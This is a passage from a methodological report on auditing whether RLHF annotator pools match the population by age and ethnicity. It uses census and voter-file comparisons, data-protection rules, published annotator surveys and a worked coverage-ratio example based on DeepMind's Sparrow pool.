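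Population registers, which the Nordic countries maintain, avoid the ten-year wait and work very well for studying age. They are much less useful for ethnicity, because a register that holds only country of birth cannot identify minorities born in the country. England and Wales have no such register, but ONS has built a substitute, the Demographic Index, from health, education and employment records. *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data*, by Plachta and Collyer, describes how the index was checked against the census for people it had missed or wrongly included.

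Voter files leave out far more people. In March 2026 a British minister cited research from 2023 estimating that seven to eight million eligible people were unregistered or incorrectly registered (Parallel Parliament, *Electoral Register*, 2026). These files also cover older people better than younger ones. Earlier research by Britain's Electoral Commission, reported in the local-government magazine The MJ, estimated that 94% of people aged 65 and over were correctly registered, compared with 71% of those aged 18 to 34.

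American companies supplement the official lists with commercial data. The Pew Research Center explains that where a state does not record race, the companies may estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. In Pew's study of five such files, accuracy on race was 67% for Black people, 72% for Hispanic people and 93% for white people, with blanks counted as errors.

Comparing these estimates with annotators' own answers can hide a gap completely. Suppose Black people make up 20% of adults and 13.4% of annotators, a coverage ratio of 0.67. If a voter file correctly labels only 67% of Black adults as Black, and mislabels nobody else as Black, it would put their share of the population at 13.4%, and the ratio would be 1. A census or a large official survey is therefore better for comparing shares of age and ethnic groups, and a voter file is worth using, despite its errors, only when an auditor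 needs records of individuals.

### Transferring the phone-location audit

The table sets out how each part of the North Carolina audit would carry over to a labelling pool.

| Part of the audit | Phone locations | Labelling pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A polling place | A group, an area or a person |
| Captured count | Extra devices on election day | Annotators, or the labels they supplied |
| True count | People who voted there that day | Members of the target population in the same group or area |
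| Source of age and ethnicity | The voter file | Annotators' own answers, official records or the make-up of their area |
| Placebo | 40 ordinary weekdays | None |

Auditing annotators is easier in some ways than auditing phone data, because a vendor knows how many annotators it has and nobody needs to estimate how many phones belonged to passers-by. If the vendor also knows each annotator's age and ethnicity, the audit avoids the ecological fallacy.

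A census is a different kind of true count, however. In North Carolina, the true count included only people who had voted in person that day, so low coverage of older voters could not mean that older people had stayed at home. A census counts everyone who could have become an annotator, including people who never heard of the work, disliked it or failed the screening. A low coverage ratio combines all these causes. To separate them, the auditor can compare the crowdworker panel with the population, the people who passed screening with the panel, and the people who supplied labels with those who passed. These comparisons require much more information from the vendor than a description of the final pool.

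The greatest loss in applying the polling-place method to annotators is the placebo test. Ordinary weekdays could serve as a placebo because the buildings were the same but nobody was voting. An equivalent for annotators would keep every feature of the areas they live in while removing any effect of age or ethnicity on who joins. No day meets both conditions, because there are no annotators to count on a day without labelling, and the same factors affect who takes part on every other day.

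This matters most when the auditor has only counts of annotators by area. Places with many older residents may also have slower internet connections, fewer students or less demand for casual work, any of which could reduce the number of annotators of every age. Four possible substitutes each do part of what the weekdays did.

The auditor could shuffle the areas' age figures thousands of times and see how often chance gives a correlation as strong as the real one. Shuffling breaks the link between each area's age figure and its internet connections or job market, so it cannot show whether those features produced the result. It also treats areas as unrelated. Because neighbouring areas tend to be alike, this makes strong chance correlations seem rarer than they are.

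Comparing with another job on the same platform is more informative. If areas with many older residents supply equally few people for preference labelling and for tagging photographs, the shortage probably comes from the platform's membership or the areas themselves. If the shortage is larger for preference labelling, the developer's screening or the job itself is the more likely cause. This comparison helps show where the shortage arises, but it isn't a true placebo test, because there is no reason to expect photograph tagging to have no shortage.

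Comparing a characteristic that should have nothing to do with joining the pool, such as month of birth, can reveal errors in the data. If people born in March are much more common in the pool than in the population record, the data were probably recorded or matched incorrectly. A similar share in both would not show that the pool resembles the population in internet connections or jobs.

For an audit that matches named individuals to a record, the best substitute is a sample whose make-up is already known. The auditor runs this sample through the same matching process, and any age gap among the matches must come from that process. Pew's study provides most of what this test needs (see the figures below). When only area counts are available, none of the four tests can replace what the weekdays provided in the original audit, so a finding from area counts alone deserves less confidence than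 the North Carolina finding.

### Comparing groups, areas or individuals

The simplest design compares each group's share of the pool with its share of the population. The vendor has to supply counts of annotators and labels for each combination of age and ethnicity, but no names. The combinations matter because a shortage of older people and a shortage of minorities can partly hide each other, as Coston and colleagues pointed out when they criticised SafeGraph's own check. This design can prove that a group is under-represented on the characteristics recorded. It fails if many annotators decline to answer or answer falsely, or if the categories do not match. The England and Wales report gives figures for 19 ethnic groups, while a platform's form may offer five. Some of the American figures are for people who chose a race "alone or in combination" with others, so one person can belong to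 several groups. Even perfect counts cannot show whether the older annotators resemble other older people.

If the vendor does not know annotators' ages or ethnicity, or refuses to share them, the auditor can compare districts instead. The vendor supplies the number of annotators in each district, and the auditor tests whether districts with more older or minority residents have lower coverage. This can show a shortage of annotators from certain kinds of places, but not which residents are missing. Annotators who disguise their location will distort the results.

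Small pools are also hard to compare area by area. If 3,000 annotators were spread evenly across England and Wales, there would be about nine in each of the 331 local authorities, and fewer than one for every ten of the 35,672 small areas that ONS uses for neighbourhood statistics. Large districts give steadier counts, but they mix neighbourhoods with very different residents. A developer with one national pool may therefore be able to detect only large gaps with this design.

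The most demanding design links individual annotators to their own records. The auditor needs names, addresses and dates of birth, and can then check stated ages and sometimes stated ethnicity. More usefully, the records may show other facts about each person. A voter file, for example, could show whether annotators over 65 vote or move house as often as other people over 65. Such differences would suggest that the people in the pool are unusual for their age and ethnicity. They would not prove that annotators prefer different answers, since no official record contains those preferences.

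No published audit appears to have linked an RLHF labelling pool to individual population records. The closest evidence comes from survey research. *Validation* reports the first check of a political survey against voter files in all fifty American states, conducted through a commercial data company. *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018), a Pew study, gives more detail on which people could not be matched. The researchers looked for members of the American Trends Panel, Pew's nationally representative survey panel, in five companies' files. They gave each company the same details, including names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses.

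The companies each matched between 50% and 79% of the 3,985 active members who had given a name, with an average of 69%. They found 91% of these members in at least one file, but only 42% in all five. The companies differed mainly in how much uncertainty they would accept. Strict matching produced an older and more politically engaged group, while looser matching found a wider range of people but risked more wrong matches.

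| Group | In no file | In all five files |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 18% | 22% |
| Aged 65 and over | 2% | 59% |
| White | 4% | 47% |
| Black | 10% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 23% | 26% |
| Moved within the past year | 14% | 14% |

Given these figures, a linked audit could badly misjudge who is in a pool. Suppose a pool has 27 people aged 65 and over for every 73 aged 18 to 29. If the auditor counted only people found in all five files, there would be about 16 matches from each group, and the audit would miss the shortage of older people. Accepting a match in any one file would greatly reduce this error, though few auditors will buy five files. By contrast, the audit would make Hispanic annotators seem scarcer than they were, because they would be harder to match.

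The study also shows that linking people to records can remove some of the error in what they report about themselves. Among panel members whom at least one file recorded as voting in the 2016 presidential election, 48% reported choosing Hillary Clinton and 45% Donald Trump, close to the official result of 48% to 46%. Among everyone who said they had voted, the split was 49% to 43%.

Crowdworkers would probably be harder to match than Pew's panel members if they are younger or move more often. The problem remains even with better records. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality reports that the share of American census records that could not be linked to other government data rose from 8.99% in 2010 to 16.39% in 2020. Records are harder to link for people of colour, immigrants, people on lower incomes and residents of institutions such as nursing homes. An auditor should therefore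 publish match rates by age and ethnicity, and treat unmatched annotators as unknown instead of dropping them.

### What data-protection law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity more than data on age. Racial or ethnic origin is a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Age is ordinary personal data, so an auditor needs a lawful basis to use it but not one of those exceptions.

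The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened the options for processing data on ethnicity by adding *Article 4a* to the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The article lets providers and deployers of AI systems and models process special-category data, which includes ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the Act's high-risk class, the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A developer could argue that a pool with few minority annotators creates such a risk, but the argument is stronger for labels about offensive or harmful answers than for labels about tone.

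The article permits this work but does not require it, and it sets several conditions. The developer may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must limit access and reuse, apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. No other party may receive or access the data, and the developer must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

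The ban on sharing affects the choice of design. Vendors usually hold annotators' details, but the article gives its permission to providers and deployers of AI, so a vendor may need a separate legal ground to count its annotators by ethnicity. A vendor that has one can do the count itself and give the developer only group totals, provided no group is so small that the totals identify someone. Pew's method, which sent panel members' race and ethnicity to five companies, would not meet the article's conditions. Annotators' explicit consent is a separate ground under the GDPR, but it brings back self-selection, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Even in Pew's panel, whose members had agreed to regular surveys, 198 people declined to give their names.

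These rules may change again. In October, the Council of the EU announced its position on amending the GDPR in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council's text would state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interest, a ground that does not require consent, when they process personal data to develop AI. It would keep the definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The changes are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

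## Finding out who is in the labelling pool

An audit also needs the annotators' ages and ethnicities, which have to come from developers and their vendors. Most available figures date from 2020 to 2022 and describe a few dozen people who chose to answer a survey.

### The published figures

OpenAI surveyed its annotators in two early projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to write summaries that people preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT's annotators in an appendix. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues tuned Anthropic's early assistant on labels from crowdworkers, some of whom also answered a survey. Google surveyed the people who rated answers from LaMDA, its 2022 chatbot model, but these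 raters judged single answers as safe or unsafe, so their ratings were not strictly preference labels.

Two later projects aimed to include a wider range of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, dates from 2025.

| Project | People the figures describe | Countries | Age | Ethnicity | Higher-education qualification |
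|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 21 who answered an optional survey | US 60%, UK 7%, Philippines 7% | 43% in their twenties, none 60 or over | White 43%, Asian 29% | 85% |
| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 | By nationality: Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | 74% under 35, none 65 or over | "Southeast Asian" 53%, White 32%, Black 11% | 89% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 28 who answered a survey | All US | 46% under 35, none 55 or over | White 68%, Asian 11%, Black 4% | 71% |
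| LaMDA safety ratings | 116 | All US | 45% under 35, 4% 65 or over | White 41%, Black 27%, Hispanic 15% | 77% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 38 countries of residence; 48% live in the US or UK | 50% under 35, 7% 65 or over | White 65%, Black 8%, Asian 6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | India 33%, Brazil 20%, US 19%, Italy 15%, France 14% | 56% under 35, 8% 55 or over | US only: White 50%, Black 12%, Asian 9%, Hispanic 7% | 78% |

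The first three surveys received 68 responses, none from anyone aged 65 or over. DeepMind's Sparrow project, with 533 respondents, is the only early one with a table large enough to compare closely with a census. Kirk and colleagues compiled the figures for the summary project and for Anthropic.

Small numbers and loose categories have already misled readers. In OpenAI's labeller survey, 53% of respondents, or ten people, gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian". *Decoding Alignment* reports this as the share based in South-East Asia, but the published questions cover nationality, not where respondents live. About four respondents were Filipino, the only South-East Asian nationality listed. About four more were Bangladeshi, and they probably ticked "Southeast Asian" because the form had no South Asian category.

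The size of Anthropic's pool is also in doubt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 115 annotators. Kirk and colleagues report 28 survey respondents, from a group that supplied more than 80% of the feedback. They list 115 respondents for a separate study by Ganguli and colleagues. The 115 figure probably comes from that study, so an auditor shouldn't treat the 28 respondents as a sample from a pool of 115.

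### Two attempts at a broader pool

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which could supply UK and US samples matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, with a minimum of 300 people each. Prolific didn't offer this service for other countries, so the researchers set up 33 separate national studies there, gave each world region a similar quota and balanced the sexes where they could.

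The census-matched samples still differed from recent census figures, and the researchers only partly corrected this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* counts 473 people in PRISM's balanced subsets for the two countries. Outside those subsets, the makeup of Prolific's membership limited the regional quotas. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, excluding the Middle East. Another 118 were born in Africa, including 91 in South Africa and 19 in Nigeria, but nobody in the dataset lives in Nigeria.

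Apart from its quotas, PRISM required participants to be fluent in English. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the task did not work on phones. This excluded people who go online only by phone, who may differ from computer owners of the same age and ethnicity. PRISM's demographic table also includes 104 people (7%) who filled in the background survey but never had a conversation with a model, and so supplied no labels.

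Meta's researchers hired labellers through a data-labelling vendor and gave it target distributions for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The targets were meant to match each country's users of generative AI rather than all its adults. The researchers had no ethnicity figures for these users, so they used the census or the best substitute. The first round of labelling, in April and May 2025, missed the targets, so they ran a second in the autumn aimed at the groups they lacked.

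Unusually, their account shows where people dropped out. The vendor could usually invite a suitable mix of annotators, but some groups were less likely to complete the labelling. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the labelling tool that staff had to help them by live video call, and their work often arrived late or incomplete. The shortage of older annotators was therefore at least partly due to the tool. For a separate survey, the same researchers used the polling company YouGov to obtain nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the five countries, matched on age, gender, education and region. Each person chose among ready-made answers to 20 prompts, which is much less work than holding several long conversations.

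To offset the remaining imbalance, the researchers selected subsets totalling 2,215 people that match their targets on age, gender and ethnicity. They count a subset as balanced if each group's share is within five percentage points of its target, or ten for people over 55 in France and Italy. This standard is loose for a small group. If the target is 8%, any share from 3% to 13% passes, a coverage ratio of about 0.4 to 1.6. In the American subset, balancing raised the Hispanic share from 7.4% to 13.7% but lowered the Black share from 11.9% to 9.7% and the Asian share from 9.2% to 6.9%.

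The subsets do not balance education. About 77% of the American annotators had completed higher education, and the share in the balanced American subset is almost the same. The ethnic categories are also coarse outside the US and Brazil. Italy's table has only Italians and foreign nationals. France's has only immigrants and non-immigrants, so a French-born annotator of Algerian descent counts as part of the majority. The paper warns against treating the subsets as fully representative.

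### What developers disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* reviews the public documents for six model families, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. Nearly all the detail about annotators comes from the first documents in each series. OpenAI has given no further information on its annotators since InstructGPT. Anthropic's document for Claude 4 names the kinds of work annotators do but does not describe the annotators. Google wrote of its first Gemini model that it considered age, gender and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these included preference labelling. Google's documents for Gemma and Alibaba's for Qwen do not describe any annotators.

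Meta described reading, writing and judgement tests for some of the people who worked on Llama 2. It reported about 1.4 million comparisons, but not how many people made them. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, it said only that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data. That same month, other Meta researchers began collecting the Community Alignment dataset, for which they published six tables on the annotators, so a large developer can evidently obtain and publish such figures when it wants to.

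For the newest models in the review, the public record does not include the number of annotators, their countries, ages, ethnicity and education, the labels each person supplied, or how many people vendors rejected or removed. Often it does not show whether developers used human preference labels at all. Lambert's complaint that preference data remained opaque in 2026 suggests that little has changed since the review. *Decoding Alignment* offers several explanations, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and agents, and the growing use of AI feedback. Developers may hold good records that they do not publish, so an auditor with access to them could learn far more than an outsider.

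### Experts, users and AI judges

Even a full description of a developer's crowdworkers would now cover only some of the labels, because harder tasks call for more educated annotators. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model searched the web to answer questions. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. Meta's vendor based pay partly on education, with rates from $28 to $90 an hour across the five countries.

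When a developer hires doctors to judge medical answers, the relevant population is the medical profession, and an auditor could check whether the doctors match it on age and ethnicity. A problem arises when the same doctors also choose between answers on tone, length or manners, because they have no special authority on those questions and are standing in for patients who weren't consulted.

Feedback from users and website visitors widens the pool but makes it nearly impossible to describe. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and Meta later used some similar data for Llama 2. On question-and-answer sites, votes serve as the preference signal, but vote totals don't include the voters' ages or ethnicities, so no one can calculate a coverage ratio. Feedback buttons inside a chatbot add self-selection, since only some users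 press them.

Users also shape the data by supplying prompts. In InstructGPT's training set for the reward model, 26,584 of 33,207 prompts came from customers. The average was 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. About 40 OpenAI contractors ranked the answers, although *Decoding Alignment* treats the data from customer prompts as preferences collected from customers. The only demographic survey covered 19 of these contractors.

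With AI feedback, a model assigns individual labels instead of a human annotator. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human labels for helpfulness and had a model judge harmlessness using a written list of principles. Meta later reported that most of its training data for Llama 3 was model-generated. Relying on models limits how much a better human pool can change the data. If AI models supply 80% of the labels and people over 65 supply 5% of the rest, older people account for 1% of all labels, and quadrupling the number they supply would raise their share to only about 4%.

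An AI judge still reflects the preferences of the people who wrote its principles and the people whose labels trained it, so an auditor has to trace both groups. If the developer publishes the principles, the auditor can read them, which is easier than interpreting thousands of unexplained choices. *Decoding Alignment* describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults contributed to the principles. The resulting model showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own list. An auditor of that model would compare those 1,000 people with the population.

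### What to ask the vendor for

An auditor who can negotiate access should ask for at least the following.

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number of annotators in each combination of age band and ethnicity, with missing answers counted separately | Separate totals can hide a missing combination |
| Number of labels from each annotator, under a random identifier, with age band and ethnicity | A few people may supply most of the data |
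| Country of residence, and country of birth if known | Each country needs its own population record |
| Numbers invited, screened, accepted and active, by group | Shows where people dropped out |
| Numbers removed and labels discarded, by group and reason | Quality checks may remove some groups more often |
| Source and date of each person's details | Old or unchecked profiles may be wrong |
| Share of labels from crowdworkers, experts, users and AI models | Shows how much of the data the other figures describe |

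Community Alignment's published tables show why the combinations matter. Of its 672 American annotators, about 82 were 55 or over and about 80 were Black. Those totals allow for anywhere from 0 to 80 Black annotators aged 55 or over, and there would be about ten if age and ethnicity were unrelated in the pool. The tables also put everyone aged 55 or over in one band, so readers can't compare the share of annotators over 65 with a census. A vendor worried that a very small cell could identify someone can merge neighbouring ethnic groups, but should keep the oldest age band separate wherever possible.

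The number of labels each person supplies can change the result just as much. *WebGPT* had 56 contractors, and the top five provided about half of the data. If 11 of the 56 (20%) had been over 55, but none of the top five, they would have supplied only about 11% of the data, assuming everyone outside the top five did the same amount of work. The vendor should have each person's label count, because it needs it to pay people or check their work. OpenAI gave each annotator on its summary project a separate profile and could assign different comparisons to different people.

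Removal records are easy to overlook. Meta's researchers removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks, equal to about a tenth of the number in the final dataset. In 9.4% of training tasks, for example, only one answer was relevant to the prompt, and anyone who missed it twice had to leave. The researchers describe the checks in detail but don't break down the removals by age. Some older annotators may have failed because the tool confused them, in which case the checks would have worsened the shortage that the second round was meant to fix.

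Vendors may reply that they cannot collect or use such details. OpenAI wrote that it could not hire contractors on demographic criteria "for legal reasons", and instead asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Meta's vendor did recruit to demographic targets, so not every vendor faces this obstacle. A ban on hiring by ethnicity also doesn't necessarily prevent a vendor from counting ethnicity after hiring, and OpenAI itself ran a voluntary survey. An auditor should ask whether the rule the vendor is citing covers hiring, data collection or both.

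### When the answers are wrong

Percentages from an optional survey describe only the people who answered. Fourteen of the 19 people who answered InstructGPT's survey were under 35. If the pool had 40 members, the other 21 could all have been older or all younger, so the true share under 35 lay somewhere between 35% and 88%. Nothing suggests either extreme, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. The survey was also anonymous, which may encourage honest answers but prevents anyone from connecting ages to labels. A survey also describes the pool at only one moment. Bai and colleagues trained on fresh feedback about once a week, and their workforce could have changed between rounds.

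Larger datasets also have missing answers to individual questions. In Community Alignment, 18% of American annotators preferred not to state their ethnicity, so the Hispanic share could be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The French age groups add up to only 88%, so the share aged 55 or over could be anywhere from 8% to 20%. An auditor should publish these ranges next to any coverage ratio. An auditor who drops the missing answers assumes that people who decline to answer resemble those who answer, which may be least true for ethnicity.

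Profiles go out of date, and free-text answers need interpretation. Some of PRISM's participants had old or incorrect Prolific details and turned out to come from countries where the researchers had not recruited. The researchers let people describe their ethnicity in their own words and received 264 different answers. They first asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort these into groups, but it classed a person who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked every answer by hand, using Prolific's ethnicity field where it existed, and agreed on 94% of cases.

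Lying about demographics distorts counts of rare groups the most. If a panel of 1,000 people has 30 members over 65, and 3% of the other 970 claim to be over 65 to qualify for better-paid studies, the panel will list 59 older people, 29 of them falsely. Its coverage ratio for older people will look about twice as high as it is. Recruiting to a quota makes this worse because the vendor seeks the profiles that people have most reason to fake.

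Implausible totals can be a sign of unreliable answers. In the LaMDA safety group, 13% identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, several times their share of the US population. Google had tried to recruit a representative group, and people could choose more than one ethnicity, so the figure may be genuine. It could also include careless or false answers, and the published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

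AI models can now supply the labels as well as the false profile. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models and said that anyone who did would not be paid. They then read a random sample of 100 texts and judged that people had written all of them. Even if they were right, a sample of that size is compatible with about 3% of texts coming from a model. The data also date from 2023, before agents could reliably carry out long tasks in a web browser. Meta's researchers removed annotators whom they suspected of using AI to write their explanations, but when annotators only choose between two answers, there is no prose to inspect.

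An AI agent registered as a 70-year-old Black woman would raise the coverage ratio for a scarce group while adding the preferences of a language model. Attention tests offer little protection, since a capable model can easily spot the one relevant answer. The auditor can instead ask the vendor to verify a random sample of annotators through identity documents and a live video call, sampling the rarest groups more heavily. If 20 of 100 sampled annotators over 65 are actually younger people, duplicate accounts or bots, the auditor should reduce that group's count by about a fifth and widen the margin of error. The auditor should keep annotators who don't reply in the results as unverified, because older people may miss a video call for the same reasons they struggled with Meta's labelling tool.

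## Measuring coverage by age and ethnicity, with a worked example

An auditor who knows the ages and ethnicities of a pool's annotators can compare them with the population. DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web for evidence, is a convenient example because its annotators all lived in the United Kingdom and their published age bands can be matched to census data. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues recruited them on a crowdworking platform for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Some annotators chose the best of several replies, and others tried to make the chatbot break a rule, such as a ban on threats. The audit below covers only this 2022 pool and is not evidence about who labels data for current models.

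### Lining up the pool and the census

Glaese and colleagues report that 3% of their annotators were 65 or over and 81% were white. Their demographic tables give percentages but not the number of annotators. The paper mentions 533 completed well-being surveys, but annotators answered one after each task, so some people may have completed several. One pilot had 100 raters, so 100 is a reasonable low estimate of the pool's size.

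The tables also don't show clearly who supplied preference labels. Many of the annotators who compared replies never did the rule-breaking task, and the researchers discarded data from anyone who failed more than a quarter of the comprehension checks. An auditor therefore has to assume that the age and ethnic mix was similar across tasks and among annotators whose data was kept.

The population figures come from the government page *Age groups*, which gives 2021 census counts by age and ethnicity for England and Wales. The counts for people aged 18 and over add up to 47,205,195, of whom 23.4% were 65 or over and 83.9% were white. Children are left out because they can't be annotators, and including them would make the population younger and less white, so the pool would look more representative than it is. Among residents of all ages, 18.6% were 65 or over according to ONS, and 81.7% were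 white according to ONS's *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022).

The Sparrow and census data still differ in two ways. Sparrow's youngest age band is 15 to 24, but the audit treats it as 18 to 24 because every annotator had a degree, so very few can have been under 18. The census table also omits Scotland, which held its census a year later, and Northern Ireland. This cannot change the ratios much, because England and Wales have nearly nine in ten of the UK's residents. Even if every adult in the other two countries were white, the coverage ratio for white annotators would fall only from 0.97 to about 0.95. If nobody there were over 65, the ratio for older people would rise only from 0.13 to 0.14.

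### The coverage ratios

For people aged 65 and over, the coverage ratio is 3 / 23.4, or 0.13. The ratios in both tables use unrounded census shares.

| Age | Sparrow annotators | Adults in England and Wales | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 11% | 10.5% | 1.05 |
| 25 to 34 | 37% | 17.1% | 2.17 |
| 35 to 44 | 24% | 16.4% | 1.46 |
| 45 to 54 | 16% | 16.8% | 0.95 |
| 55 to 64 | 9% | 15.9% | 0.57 |
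| 65 and over | 3% | 23.4% | 0.13 |

Coverage peaks among people aged 25 to 34 and falls in every later band. People over 65 made up 3% of annotators, about an eighth of their share of the population. That 3% is the sum of two rounded figures (2% aged 65 to 74 and 1% aged 75 to 84), so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, and the ratio of annotator share to population share could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.17.

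For ethnicity, the auditor must first map Sparrow's 12 categories to the five broad groups in the census. Here "Asian" combines South, East and South East Asian, "Black" combines four categories, and "Other" includes Latino and Middle Eastern annotators, some of whom might have chosen a different group on a census form.

| Ethnicity | Sparrow annotators | Adults in England and Wales | Coverage ratio |
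|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81% | 83.9% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 8% | 8.6% | 0.93 |
| Black | 4% | 3.7% | 1.09 |
| Mixed | 5% | 1.9% | 2.64 |
| Other | 4% | 2.0% | 2.02 |

The annotators' percentages add up to 102, either because of rounding or because some people chose two categories. Rounding matters most for small groups. The Black share is the sum of four rounded figures and could be from 2.5% to 6%, which gives a coverage ratio between 0.68 and 1.64. Still, the three largest groups are close to parity, so an auditor who looked only at ethnicity would have had little reason to worry about this pool.

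That conclusion needs a check, because the pool was so young. Ethnic minorities make up 24.1% of adults under 25 but only 6.4% of those over 65, so any pool short of older people should have more minority annotators than the 16.1% found among all adults. The auditor can work out how many more by applying the minority share in each age band to Sparrow's own ages:

0.11 × 24.1% + 0.37 × 21.3% + 0.24 × 22.9% + 0.16 × 17.1% + 0.09 × 11.5% + 0.03 × 6.4% = 20.0%

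The actual figure was 19% if we subtract the white share from 100%, or 21% if we add up the other groups. Minority annotators as a whole were therefore about as common as we would expect in a pool this young.

It may have been hiding a narrower one. South Asian annotators made up 4% of the pool. People of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin make up 6.2% of adults, and the same age calculation gives an expected 7.7%, so South Asian people had roughly half the expected presence. East Asian and South East Asian annotators made up the difference in the broad Asian group. The requirement to be a native English speaker could have caused this, though the figures are too small and too heavily rounded to be sure. (Anyone repeating the calculation should use the counts in *Age groups*. Its percentages for individual Asian groups are in the wrong columns. The page puts 16.9% of Indian people at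 ages 18 to 24, while its own counts give 8.5%.)

The degree requirement probably explains part of the age gap. If, for illustration, people over 65 were half as likely as younger adults to have a degree, they would be about 13% of graduates. A pool drawn evenly from graduates would then have a coverage ratio of 0.57 for that age group. Sparrow's 3% is less than a quarter of that 13%, so most of the shortage would need another explanation, such as the platform's membership or who took up the work.

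Some later pools did better on age. People over 65 made up 7.1% of PRISM's participants and 8.3% of the 530 people in its follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026). The follow-up had 44 participants over 65, which was 42% of the number in PRISM, compared with 27% for those aged 18 to 24. A few people may have moved up an age band between the studies, but older participants seem to have been at least as willing as younger ones to return. PRISM covers dozens of countries, so dividing these shares by Britain's 23.4% would not give a meaningful coverage ratio.

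### Whether chance could explain the gap

A small pool can miss a group by chance. To test for this, the auditor calculates how often a random draw of the same size from the adult population would contain so few members of the group. If the pool has n members and the group's share of the population is p, the expected number of group members is n × p, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count.

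With 100 annotators, a random draw should include about 23 people over 65. The chance of drawing three or fewer is about 1 in 80 million. With 533 annotators, we would expect 125 people over 65 but observe about 16, which is even less likely to happen by chance. People over 65 are therefore underrepresented whichever pool size is correct.

A coverage ratio also needs an interval. The Wilson interval suits small percentages because, unlike the simplest formula, it never goes below zero. If s is the group's observed share and z is 1.96, the 95% interval for the share is:

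(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Dividing both ends by the group's share of the population gives the interval for the coverage ratio.

| Assumed number of annotators | People over 65: coverage ratio and interval | White people: coverage ratio and interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.36) | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.04) |
| 533 | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.97 (0.92 to 1.00) |

The interval for older people stays far below 1 at either size. The white share is consistent with parity, though only barely at 533 annotators.

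The test assumes that each annotator was an independent random draw from the adult population, which is false. People chose to join the platform, DeepMind's rules excluded most of them, and the rest decided whether to take the job. A tiny p-value shows only that random draws would be very unlikely to produce this pool, not which of these steps caused the gap.

The interval depends on the same assumption. If the tables cover every annotator, the share over 65 in that pool is known exactly, apart from rounding and wrong answers. An interval is useful for estimating what the same recruitment method would produce next time. It will be too narrow if people joined in clusters, for example after a link circulated among students at one university, because 50 students who arrived together provide less information about recruitment than 50 people who arrived separately. Quotas make the interval too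 wide, because they keep the shares steadier than random selection would.

### What small pools can reveal

A pool of a few dozen people gives stronger evidence of a recruitment skew when the missing group is a larger share of the population. If a group makes up 22% of the population, the chance that 40 random draws include none of its members is 0.78^40, or about 0.00005, so its absence from a pool of 40 is strong evidence of a skew. If a group makes up 5%, the chance is 0.95^40, or about 0.13, so random recruitment would miss it about one time in eight.

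Partial shortages are harder to detect than complete absence. The last column below shows roughly how many annotators an auditor needs for a standard test at the 5% significance level to detect a coverage ratio of 0.5 four times out of five.

| Group | Share of adults in England and Wales | Chance that 40 random draws include none | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | Draws to detect a ratio of 0.5 |
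|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 23.4% | 0.00002 | 12 | about 90 |
| All ethnic minorities | 16.1% | 0.0009 | 18 | about 140 |
| Black | 3.7% | 0.22 | 81 | about 700 |
| Ethnic minorities aged 65 and over | 1.5% | 0.55 | 199 | about 1,700 |

A random pool of 40 annotators would be more likely than not to include no older people from ethnic minorities, so an auditor who finds none learns almost nothing about how the developer recruited. The absence still matters, because the model gets no labels from that group whether the cause was chance or recruitment.

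The choice of population affects these probabilities too. None of the 19 people who answered InstructGPT's survey was 65 or over. If they had been drawn at random from British adults, the chance of that would be below 1%. But many were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and the Philippines and Bangladesh have much younger populations than Britain. If 10% of the relevant adults were 65 or over, a random sample of 19 would include none of them about 14% of the time.

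### Why separate tables for age and ethnicity are not enough

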